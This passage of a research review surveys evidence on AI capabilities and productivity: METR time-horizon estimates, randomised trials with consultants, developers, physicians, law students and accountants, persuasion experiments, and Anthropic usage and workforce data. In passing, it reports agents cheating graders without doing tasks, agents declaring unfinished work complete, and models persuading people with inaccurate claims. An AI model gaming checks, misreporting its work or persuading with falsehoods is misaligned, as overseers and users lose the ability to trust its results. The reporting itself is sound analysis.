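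The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first estimates of the model's time horizon: 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and only 27 minutes for 80% success. Those figures imply a *β* of about 0.58. With that value, the curve predicts 71% success on one-hour tasks and 39% on ten-hour tasks.

A model can always pass some tasks at its 50% horizon and always fail others of the same length, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

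### From four minutes to sixteen hours

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
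| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision that enlarged the test to 228 tasks. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR, and the Mythos figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026). In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January figures for the 2025 models may be slightly too high.

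The 2025 paper estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January revision left that long-run figure almost unchanged, at 196 days, but found faster growth in recent years, with a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 (95% interval: 107 to 161 days) and 89 days for models released since 2024. By October 2026, according to Metavert, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 129 days, or just over four months.

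Some of this acceleration came from the new tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The revision cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made growth between them look faster even though the models had not changed.

### Running out of long tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and few failures remain. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. No task takes more than 30 hours, and only five take 16 or more. METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models for which it has no horizon. The best models of late 2026 are stronger than Mythos Preview, so their horizons are probably longer, but these tasks can't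 measure how much longer.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." A handful of tasks can change the result a lot. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model had done very well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop simply reflects the small number of long tasks.

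Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one. The real model's occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve, so it crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. Counting those attempts as successes almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

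METR is also unsure how long its tasks take people. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Its analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Allowing for these errors might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though METR stresses that this correction is very uncertain.

The people who set the human completion times are another weak point. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that they are a small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR describes them as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom attended leading universities. If they were all twice as fast as typical programmers, every horizon would be half as long as it would be using typical programmers' times, but the doubling time would be the same.

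ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this more fully. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers. In that case, it would have understated the length of those tasks, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

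Even if every task were timed perfectly, equal steps on the chart needn't be equally hard. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), allowing difficulty to rise unevenly with task length. They found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth in time horizons between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 fell within the 2-to-30-minute range, so it may represent less progress than it appears to.

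Agents also sometimes cheat by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task, for instance by exploiting an error in how the program checks the answer. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. METR re-scores the runs that its reviewers catch, so the results on the longest tasks depend on how thoroughly the reviewers check.

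METR responded to the shortage in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks far longer than the old ones and some tasks with no clear right answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

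### Why success falls faster with length in software

METR's horizons are for tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a July 2025 follow-up study, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though horizons were much longer in some fields than in others. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the range were a thousandfold, a model with a 16-hour horizon in one field could have a horizon of about a minute in another.

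The July study didn't report how steeply success falls with length in each field, as Mertens and colleagues point out. Their own survey, in which workers rated short written answers, is the main evidence that the decline can be much gentler elsewhere. They fitted METR's data in the same way as their own and got a slope of −1.08, compared with −0.27 for the survey. The slope is the change in the log-odds of success when a task becomes ten times as long. For a model that succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks, the two slopes give:

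| Time a person needs | Success at METR's slope (−1.08) | Success at the survey's slope (−0.27) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 82% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 34% | 53% |
| 100 hours | 15% | 47% |

If METR's slope is right, task length is a useful guide to what a model can do, and a manager might give the model the short jobs and keep the long ones. That policy would gain little if the survey's slope is right.

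A single model's success rate seems to fall more steeply with task length than a slope of −1.08. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope of about −2, and Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons give about −1.3. The −1.08 curve is probably flatter because it combines strong and weak models. This could have flattened the survey's curve too, but Mertens and colleagues fitted each model separately and, with few exceptions, found no steeper pattern.

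They also tested whether METR's very short tasks were responsible, since nearly every model can do tasks like naming the file that holds a password. Without the shortest tasks, METR's slope was still −0.99. Errors in the survey's reported times don't seem to be a sufficient explanation either, because the times would have to be off by a typical factor of 5.5. METR's figures imply that its researchers are typically off by about a factor of two when they estimate how long a software task takes. Survey respondents may be less careful, but probably not by that much.

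Mertens and colleagues did not test the explanation they consider potentially more important, which is that METR's tasks are mostly determinate, meaning that the result is either right or wrong. A program with one bad line may not run at all, but a reader can forgive a weak paragraph in a training plan. A longer program has more places for a fatal mistake, and the small risks multiply as they do under all-or-nothing marking. The actual decline is milder than this multiplication would produce, presumably because agents notice and fix many of their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues credit much of the growth in horizons to this ability.

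Some evidence supports this explanation. The survey's computing tasks have a slope of only −0.29, so the subject alone can't account for the difference. Those tasks required a written answer, which a person read but nobody ran. By contrast, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents inside the company succeeded on 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That works out to a slope of about −1.5, although two groups of tasks are weak evidence for a curve. The flat results from the Remote Labor Index fit the explanation less well, since its projects also had to work as finished files, but its mix of work may hide a decline.

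### What passing a test leaves out

Besides passing tests, a programmer's change should be readable, follow the project's conventions, and not make later changes harder. SWE-bench, a widely used coding test, gives models real problems from open-source projects and runs automatic tests on their fixes. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, an engineer's review of METR's work, reports that METR checked whether the projects' maintainers, who decide what enters the code, would accept fixes that had passed. The maintainers rejected about half, for poor code quality and broken conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

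Counting maintainers' rejections drastically shortens a model's time horizon. If maintainers rejected half of all passing code, whatever the length of the task, a model that passed every test would produce acceptable code only 50% of the time. A model that failed any tests would have no 50% horizon for acceptable code. This calculation overstates the practical problem, because maintainers also send code back to human contributors, who then revise it. An agent that can respond to comments might get much more of its work accepted, but somebody has to read the code and write the comments, and automatic tests don't measure that time.

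METR has likewise found that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than by an algorithm. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real ones. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or conditions that change during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, so messiness seems to lower the horizon without slowing its growth.

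Another difference is that METR times people who are new to the code, as a freelancer or new employee would be. On a small set of fixes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a newcomer 16 hours might therefore take a colleague who knows the code one to three hours.

That partly reconciles METR's figures with OpenAI's. The October success rates imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours for real research work. If OpenAI based its time estimates on researchers who know the code, Mythos Preview's 16 hours would adjust to roughly the same figure. But OpenAI's agents in October were probably more capable than Mythos Preview, so familiarity with the code may not explain the whole gap. The kind of work also mattered a great deal, as agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25%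 of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

The gap is wider at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates the 80% horizon for real work at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, with the OpenAI figure adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates for current models on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Familiarity accounted for at most a factor of 18 in METR's comparison, so other differences must contribute, probably including how vague real requests are.

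Naam is right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of an employee's work, but the criticism is less convincing about the speed of progress. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents went from 23% to 46% on the two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on the longer ones. At those success rates, the length of task agents could handle doubled roughly every three to five months, about as fast as on METR's chart. Naam finds that the length they could handle with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October. Both findings can be true if agents are improving quickly on long tasks but still fail too many short ones to be left unchecked.

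## Experiments that set professionals beside models

Time horizons and pass rates describe what models do alone, but many professionals use a model as an assistant. To measure how much this helps, researchers have run experiments that randomly assign who may use AI, or for which tasks. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the most skilled or motivated people all end up in the same group, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI. These experiments provide stronger evidence than users' impressions, but their results apply only to the people, tasks and models tested, and the tasks usually take minutes or a few hours.

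In 2023, researchers wanted to know whether AI helps workers. By 2026, models had improved, and some researchers were asking whether having a worker involved still makes the AI's output any better.

### Writers and consultants in 2023

Early experiments found large benefits. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. In the version published in *Science*, which covers 453 people, ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023).

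The weaker writers gained the most, so the gap between participants narrowed. The averages don't show whether ChatGPT helped them write better or they handed in text that was mostly ChatGPT's.

In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, the effect of GPT-4 depended heavily on the task. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, randomly assigned 758 consultants to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts. On an 18-part creative assignment about a new product, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work, finished 25.1% faster and produced results of 40% higher quality than those without AI.

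The other assignment was a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. To solve it, consultants had to check a spreadsheet against interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had GPT-4.

This drop shows that capable people can accept a wrong answer from a model on a problem that most of their colleagues solve unaided. It doesn't show how often AI misleads consultants, because the researchers chose a case that GPT-4 would get wrong. Today's agents combine spreadsheets and documents far better than GPT-4 did in 2023, so they might well solve this case. People may still trust agents too much on cases the agents can't solve.

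### Developers who expected to be faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial that used real software work. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 bugs and features they already planned to work on, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then allowed or forbade AI at random, with equal odds, for nearly every task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

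The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. AI also had less room to help because the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew the code well. Newcomers, who usually need much longer for the same fix, might have gained more. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues stress that the result doesn't mean AI is useless elsewhere or that later models won't help.

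The trial's finding about perception may matter more in the long run. People who had just done the work and recorded their own hours were wrong about whether AI had made them faster or slower, so claims of speed-ups based on workers' impressions deserve some doubt.

A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first, and covered more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more), and neither result rules out zero effect.

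METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them by hand. One described avoiding work that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Working hours also became hard to count because people did other things while an agent was running.

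METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but when asked about the value of their work, respondents gave median estimates of between 1.4 and 2 times. These answers can differ because AI makes it easy to build things that are nice to have but not very important, such as an interactive dashboard. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and judged that both had overstated the increase. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

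### The person, the model and the two together

Comparing people with and without AI can't show how much the person contributes. For that, the model also has to do the task alone. A few trials in medicine and law have made all three comparisons:

| Work and participants | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 50 physicians (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
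| Diagnosis, 70 physicians (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Court filings, 66 law students (Worledge and colleagues) | 88% | 94% | 93% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues. Physicians worked through complex written cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 barely improved their scores, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher. The physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

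Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, responded by designing a better way for physicians and AI to work together. Their version of GPT-4 assessed each case itself, then listed where it agreed and disagreed with the physician. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who committed to an answer before seeing it averaged 82%. The AI alone scored 90% or 87% (the paper reports both figures), based on only 30 answers, which wasn't significantly higher than the assisted physicians' scores. The new design closed most of the gap that Goh and colleagues had found, but there was still no sign that physicians using the AI did better than the AI alone.

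The physicians and the AI seem to have influenced each other. The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. That would make it less useful as a second opinion.

In a legal experiment, people did slightly better than the AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant never responded. Before the court rules for the company that bought the debt, court staff should check that the filing meets a list of legal requirements, such as evidence of the last payment date. They have about four minutes per case. The researchers used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to build an assistant that gives a verdict on each requirement and highlights the supporting passages.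 Law students who used it were more accurate than those who didn't, and took 26% less time.

Students with the assistant also beat the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by about a point on average, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They caught most of its mistakes, but since their overall accuracy was hardly any better, they must also have overruled many of its correct verdicts.

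Accuracy is a weak measure here because most filings met most requirements. The paper's counts imply that a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would also have been right about 94% of the time. The number of defects caught is more informative, and by that measure the assistant was a real help to the students. Of 89 defects across all the requirements, students working alone found about 67 and students with the assistant found about 75.

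Better answers on written cases may not lead to better results for patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers were randomly assigned to work with or without AI assistance. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. Failures were so rare that the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

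### When the person is the weaker partner

A much larger set of experiments produced results similar to those of the medical trials. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find 420 peer-reviewed papers and combine their results. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations (a unit based on how much results vary within a group), enough to lift an average performer above about 70% of unaided ones. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

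According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the team's 2024 analysis found that combining people and AI helped when the person was better than the AI (+0.46) and hurt when the AI was better (−0.54). This is likely because someone who is better at a task can usually tell when the AI is wrong, while someone who is worse at it will often reject good advice. If so, human review could start to lower quality as models improve, at least where the reviewer can overrule the model without new evidence.

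The average loss is probably somewhat exaggerated. When a person and a model are about equally good, whichever scores higher in an experiment does so partly by luck, and the combination is then compared with that inflated score. Peer review also takes time, so many of the papers must concern older models. The results varied enormously between experiments. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that dividing the work may not be the cause.

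Office work that involves many related files may be an exception. In *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (May 2026), 20 experts who could use agents met significantly more of the marking criteria than agents working alone, on both easy and hard tasks. Agents have improved since then.

### Twelve accountants and a perfect score

In October 2026, Mercor published an experiment that was supposed to measure how much AI helps accountants. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants averaging about five and a half years' experience. They did four tasks from the month-end close, when a company finalises its accounts for the month. Each task required searching the company's files for the right figures, doing the calculations and delivering a table.

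Working without AI, the accountants averaged about 37%, and the best of them scored below Claude Opus 5, which got 100% on each of its 20 attempts. Most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours, while Claude always finished in under ten minutes. Among earlier models, GPT-4o scored close to zero, OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in the spring of 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69% that summer.

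Mercor could not run the experiment it had planned because Claude got a perfect score on its own. An accountant with Claude's help could at best have matched that score, so the experiment could not have measured any benefit from working together. Mercor instead compared unaided people with AI.

Claude cost $0.21 for each criterion it met, while the accountants, at the median US wage, cost $10.35, or 49 times as much. Part of that gap comes from paying the accountants for time that produced wrong figures. If they met 37% of the criteria, an accountant who met them all in the same time would have cost about $3.80 per criterion, still 18 times as much as Claude. None of these costs includes checking the work.

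The licensed professionals' average of 37% reflects the difficulty of the tasks as much as the ability of the people. Mercor had simplified the tasks from its accounting benchmark, whose writers designed them to defeat AI models. They contain realistic but well-hidden requirements that build on one another, so one overlooked number could ruin most of a table. The writers had expected a junior accountant to score about 30% and a mid-level one about 55%. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no prior knowledge of the company, which an accountant on the job would build up over months.

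The tasks involved no contact with clients and didn't require deciding what to ask. They mainly tested searching files and following detailed instructions, which Barton says are the skills that models are best at. Four tasks are also too few to represent a profession, and twenty perfect attempts at them are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14% on those tasks. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model met only 56.4% of the criteria on the full benchmark in July.

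Still, the experiment is good evidence that a leading model, given all the files and a well-defined accounting task of an hour or two, is now faster, cheaper and more accurate than these accountants were. Many accountants do some work of that kind every month.

### Debate champions and canvassers

Persuasion is a different kind of work because it has no single right answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are unusually good at persuasion. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

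The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions, also chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
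| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

As coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

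Speed explains most of the AI's lead. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. The tie suggests that the AI had led by making more arguments rather than better ones. The unrestricted result is still the relevant one for judging who does the job better, because a campaign would have no reason to slow its AI down.

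The researchers also tested persuasion with real money, giving participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

These were typed conversations between strangers, and the participants were paid. Canvassers might do better face to face, and a salesperson who has known a client for years has an advantage that the experiment left out. The researchers also prevented people from pasting in prepared text. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new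 donation.

Persuaders also need to be accurate, and some models made far more inaccurate claims than the human persuaders did. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. A charity that replaced its canvassers with AI might raise more money per conversation, but it would need someone to check what the AI was telling donors.

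## What models are used for at work, and what employers and statistics show

In most experiments, researchers choose the tasks. AI companies' records show which tasks people choose to bring to a model, and they cover far more work than any experiment could. But the records end with the conversation, so they seldom show whether anyone could use the result. Data from employers and national statistics give some evidence of what happened afterward.

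### How a conversation becomes a task

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Anthropic's Claude models. The January edition (Anthropic, 2026) draws on one week of usage in November 2025. It samples a million conversations from the chat product, Claude.ai, and a million records from the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

Claude reads the transcripts in place of a researcher to protect users' privacy. It assigns each one to an O*NET task, so a request to find out why a program crashes might count as modifying software to correct errors. It then answers other questions, such as whether the user wanted help with work, how long a professional would have needed, and whether Claude succeeded. Anthropic's researchers compared some of these labels with their own on a small set of chats whose users had sent feedback. They describe the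 labels as directionally accurate, not exact.

The match to O*NET is coarse. The same debugging task can mean correcting one small error or reworking an entire codebase. The label also reflects the topic of the conversation, not the user's occupation, so a shop owner who asks about a lease may count towards lawyers' work.

### What people bring to Claude

Models are used most for software. In November 2025, computing and mathematics made up a third of chats and nearly half of API records, and fixing errors in programs made up 6% of chats and about a tenth of API records. Only 46% of chats were for work, compared with 74% of API records. Coursework made up 19% of chats and personal matters the other 35%.

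The chats still covered more than 3,000 different work tasks, roughly a sixth of the O*NET list. The ten most common made up 24% of chats in November. Anthropic (2026) found in the next edition that their share had fallen to 19% by February 2026. Part of the fall came from programmers moving from the chat window to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs through the API. Students on winter break and an influx of casual users also changed the mix of tasks.

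Businesses have also been automating some routine office work. Office and administrative tasks rose by 3 percentage points between August and November 2025, to 13% of API records. These included sorting emails, drafting replies, processing invoices and booking appointments. Customer support, such as help with payments and bills, is also common in the API data. Between November and February, the shares of records for sales outreach and for automated trading and market monitoring each at least doubled.

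Documents and reports are the most common output of work-related chats, at 20% of conversations, according to the June edition from Anthropic (2026). Explanations follow at 9%, email drafts at 7%, and analyses and summaries at 6%. GDPval and the MIT survey tested these kinds of deliverables, which is some evidence that their tasks were relevant.

Anthropic's best-known figure is that people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs, up from 36% in an earlier edition. Once a task has appeared in enough conversations, it counts permanently, so some of the rise could come simply from looking at more samples. In February, another million chats barely changed the figure because nearly all of their tasks had appeared before. Models had improved in the meantime, but people seem to have used them mainly for more or harder versions of familiar work.

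Anthropic calculates "effective AI coverage" to better estimate the share of a job that Claude could do. It multiplies Claude's success rate on each task in its data by the share of working time the task takes, then adds up the results. Suppose a job consists of three tasks that take 20, 15 and 5 hours a week. Claude succeeds at the first 70% of the time and at the second 50% of the time, and nobody uses it for the third. Effective coverage is (14 + 7.5) ÷ 40, or 54%.

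By this measure, data entry clerks are among the most affected workers. Claude appears in only two of their nine tasks, but one of those fills most of their day. Radiologists also score highly because they spend much of their time interpreting images and writing reports, and Claude rates its own work on both as successful. The radiologist result is doubtful, since a patient's question about a scan could count as a radiologist's work, and Claude had no confirmed diagnosis to check its answer against. Anthropic similarly cautions that conversations matched to a teacher's task of giving lectures may not shorten any lectures.

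### Delegated outright or worked on together

Claude also sorts conversations by how the person and the model divide the work. Anthropic counts two patterns as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user hands over the task too, but reports back on the result as needed. Anthropic counts three other patterns as augmentation: learning about a subject, improving a piece of work together over several rounds, and asking Claude to check the user's own work.

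| Sample | Chats: automation | Of which directive | Chats: augmentation | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 27% | 56% | – |
| August 2025 | 49% | 39% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 32% | 52% | about 75% |

The 77% comes from the September 2025 edition, in which Anthropic first examined business use. In February 2026, augmentation rose slightly again in chats, and automation fell sharply in the API data. By this measure, people did not steadily hand over more of their work as models improved. Some of the change may be due to the sorting method, because Anthropic used a newer model to sort the November conversations than the August ones.

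Chat data also misses a growing share of delegated work, because users increasingly turn to agents when they want to hand over a whole job. In the June edition, the typical chat that produces a blog post or article involves 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that produces one has a single human instruction. Claude rated its own freedom to make decisions from 1 to 5, and its ratings averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chats. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more within the same kinds of work, and the rest from differences in what they asked for.

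People may still check work counted here as "automation". A manager who asks for a report in one message may spend an hour correcting it in another program, and Anthropic would still classify the conversation as directive.

### How often it succeeds

In November 2025, Claude rated its own work as successful in 67% of chats and 49% of API records. The self-rated success rate was 78% for help with everyday personal matters and 61% for software development.

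Claude graded its own work from the transcript alone, so it couldn't run a program or learn that a client had rejected a report. Zapier found that agents often declare unfinished tasks complete, which is a good reason not to treat these figures as precise. But the API figure may be too low, because Anthropic can see only one request and one response at a time there, sometimes from the middle of a longer job. A correct intermediate step can then look like an unfinished task.

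Success rates fell as tasks got longer. In the API data, they dropped from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% for those of five hours or more, and the fitted line reached 50% at 3.5 hours. METR found a steeper decline in software. At METR's slope, a model that succeeded at 60% of half-hour tasks would succeed at only about 30% of seven-hour ones. In chats, success rates fell more slowly than in the API data, and extrapolating the fitted line puts the 50% point at about 19 hours. Anthropic suggests that this is because conversation breaks a long task into smaller steps and lets the user correct mistakes along the way.

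Another possible explanation is that users choose which tasks to give Claude. Someone who expects it to fail at a week-long project won't ask, so the long tasks in the data are probably the more suitable ones. A better model also might not raise the success rate, because people would give it harder work.

Experience with Claude seems to help. Anthropic reports that in February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The gap was 3 points when comparing people doing the same narrowly defined task, and 4 points after also accounting for the model, the type of use and the country. Longer-term users may have learned how to ask, but people who got poor results in their first months may also have given up, which would leave a more successful group even if nobody had learned anything.

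### Inside an AI company

Anthropic's own study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were logging six hours for every hour that employees worked. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that Claude spent around 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person to respond. If the logged hours include that waiting, the agents were active for only a little over one hour per employee hour.

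Output per person rose quickly between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026:

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code changes per engineer | 5.1 times |
| Data queries per data scientist | 3.1 times |
| Contracts per legal worker | 3.1 times |
| Deals per salesperson | 1.7 times |

Wilmers and colleagues also followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This makes it less likely that Anthropic had merely hired more productive people, but a boom in demand could also have raised output. A company whose product is selling fast will close more deals per salesperson and sign more contracts per lawyer with or without AI. The number of code changes is an even weaker measure of value, since an agent can split one improvement into many small changes. The researchers warn that more code isn't necessarily better code, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level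 Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

The researchers' findings about checking are more convincing. Even employees outside technical departments would need half the working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. Staff responded by building tools to monitor the agents and spending time on what the researchers call meta-work. One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention." GDPval's time estimates also suggest that the time needed for checking is a limit.

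Junior staff fell from 21% of Anthropic's technical employees in early 2025 to 14% by mid-2026, and their share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. In an April survey, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they were hiring less because of AI. But Anthropic had tripled in size in a year, and if its technical staff had also tripled, the number of junior employees would have doubled even as their share of the technical staff fell.

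A year earlier, in August 2025, a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers showed more clearly how much employees could delegate. They could completely hand over up to 20% of their tasks, mainly tedious ones, according to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025). Most other companies will be further behind, because Anthropic's staff know the product unusually well and had redesigned their work around it. The researchers caution that much of this can't transfer to the wider economy. Two of the four researchers also work at Anthropic as economists, and the company benefits from evidence that Claude is useful.

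### Two-thirds of French firms

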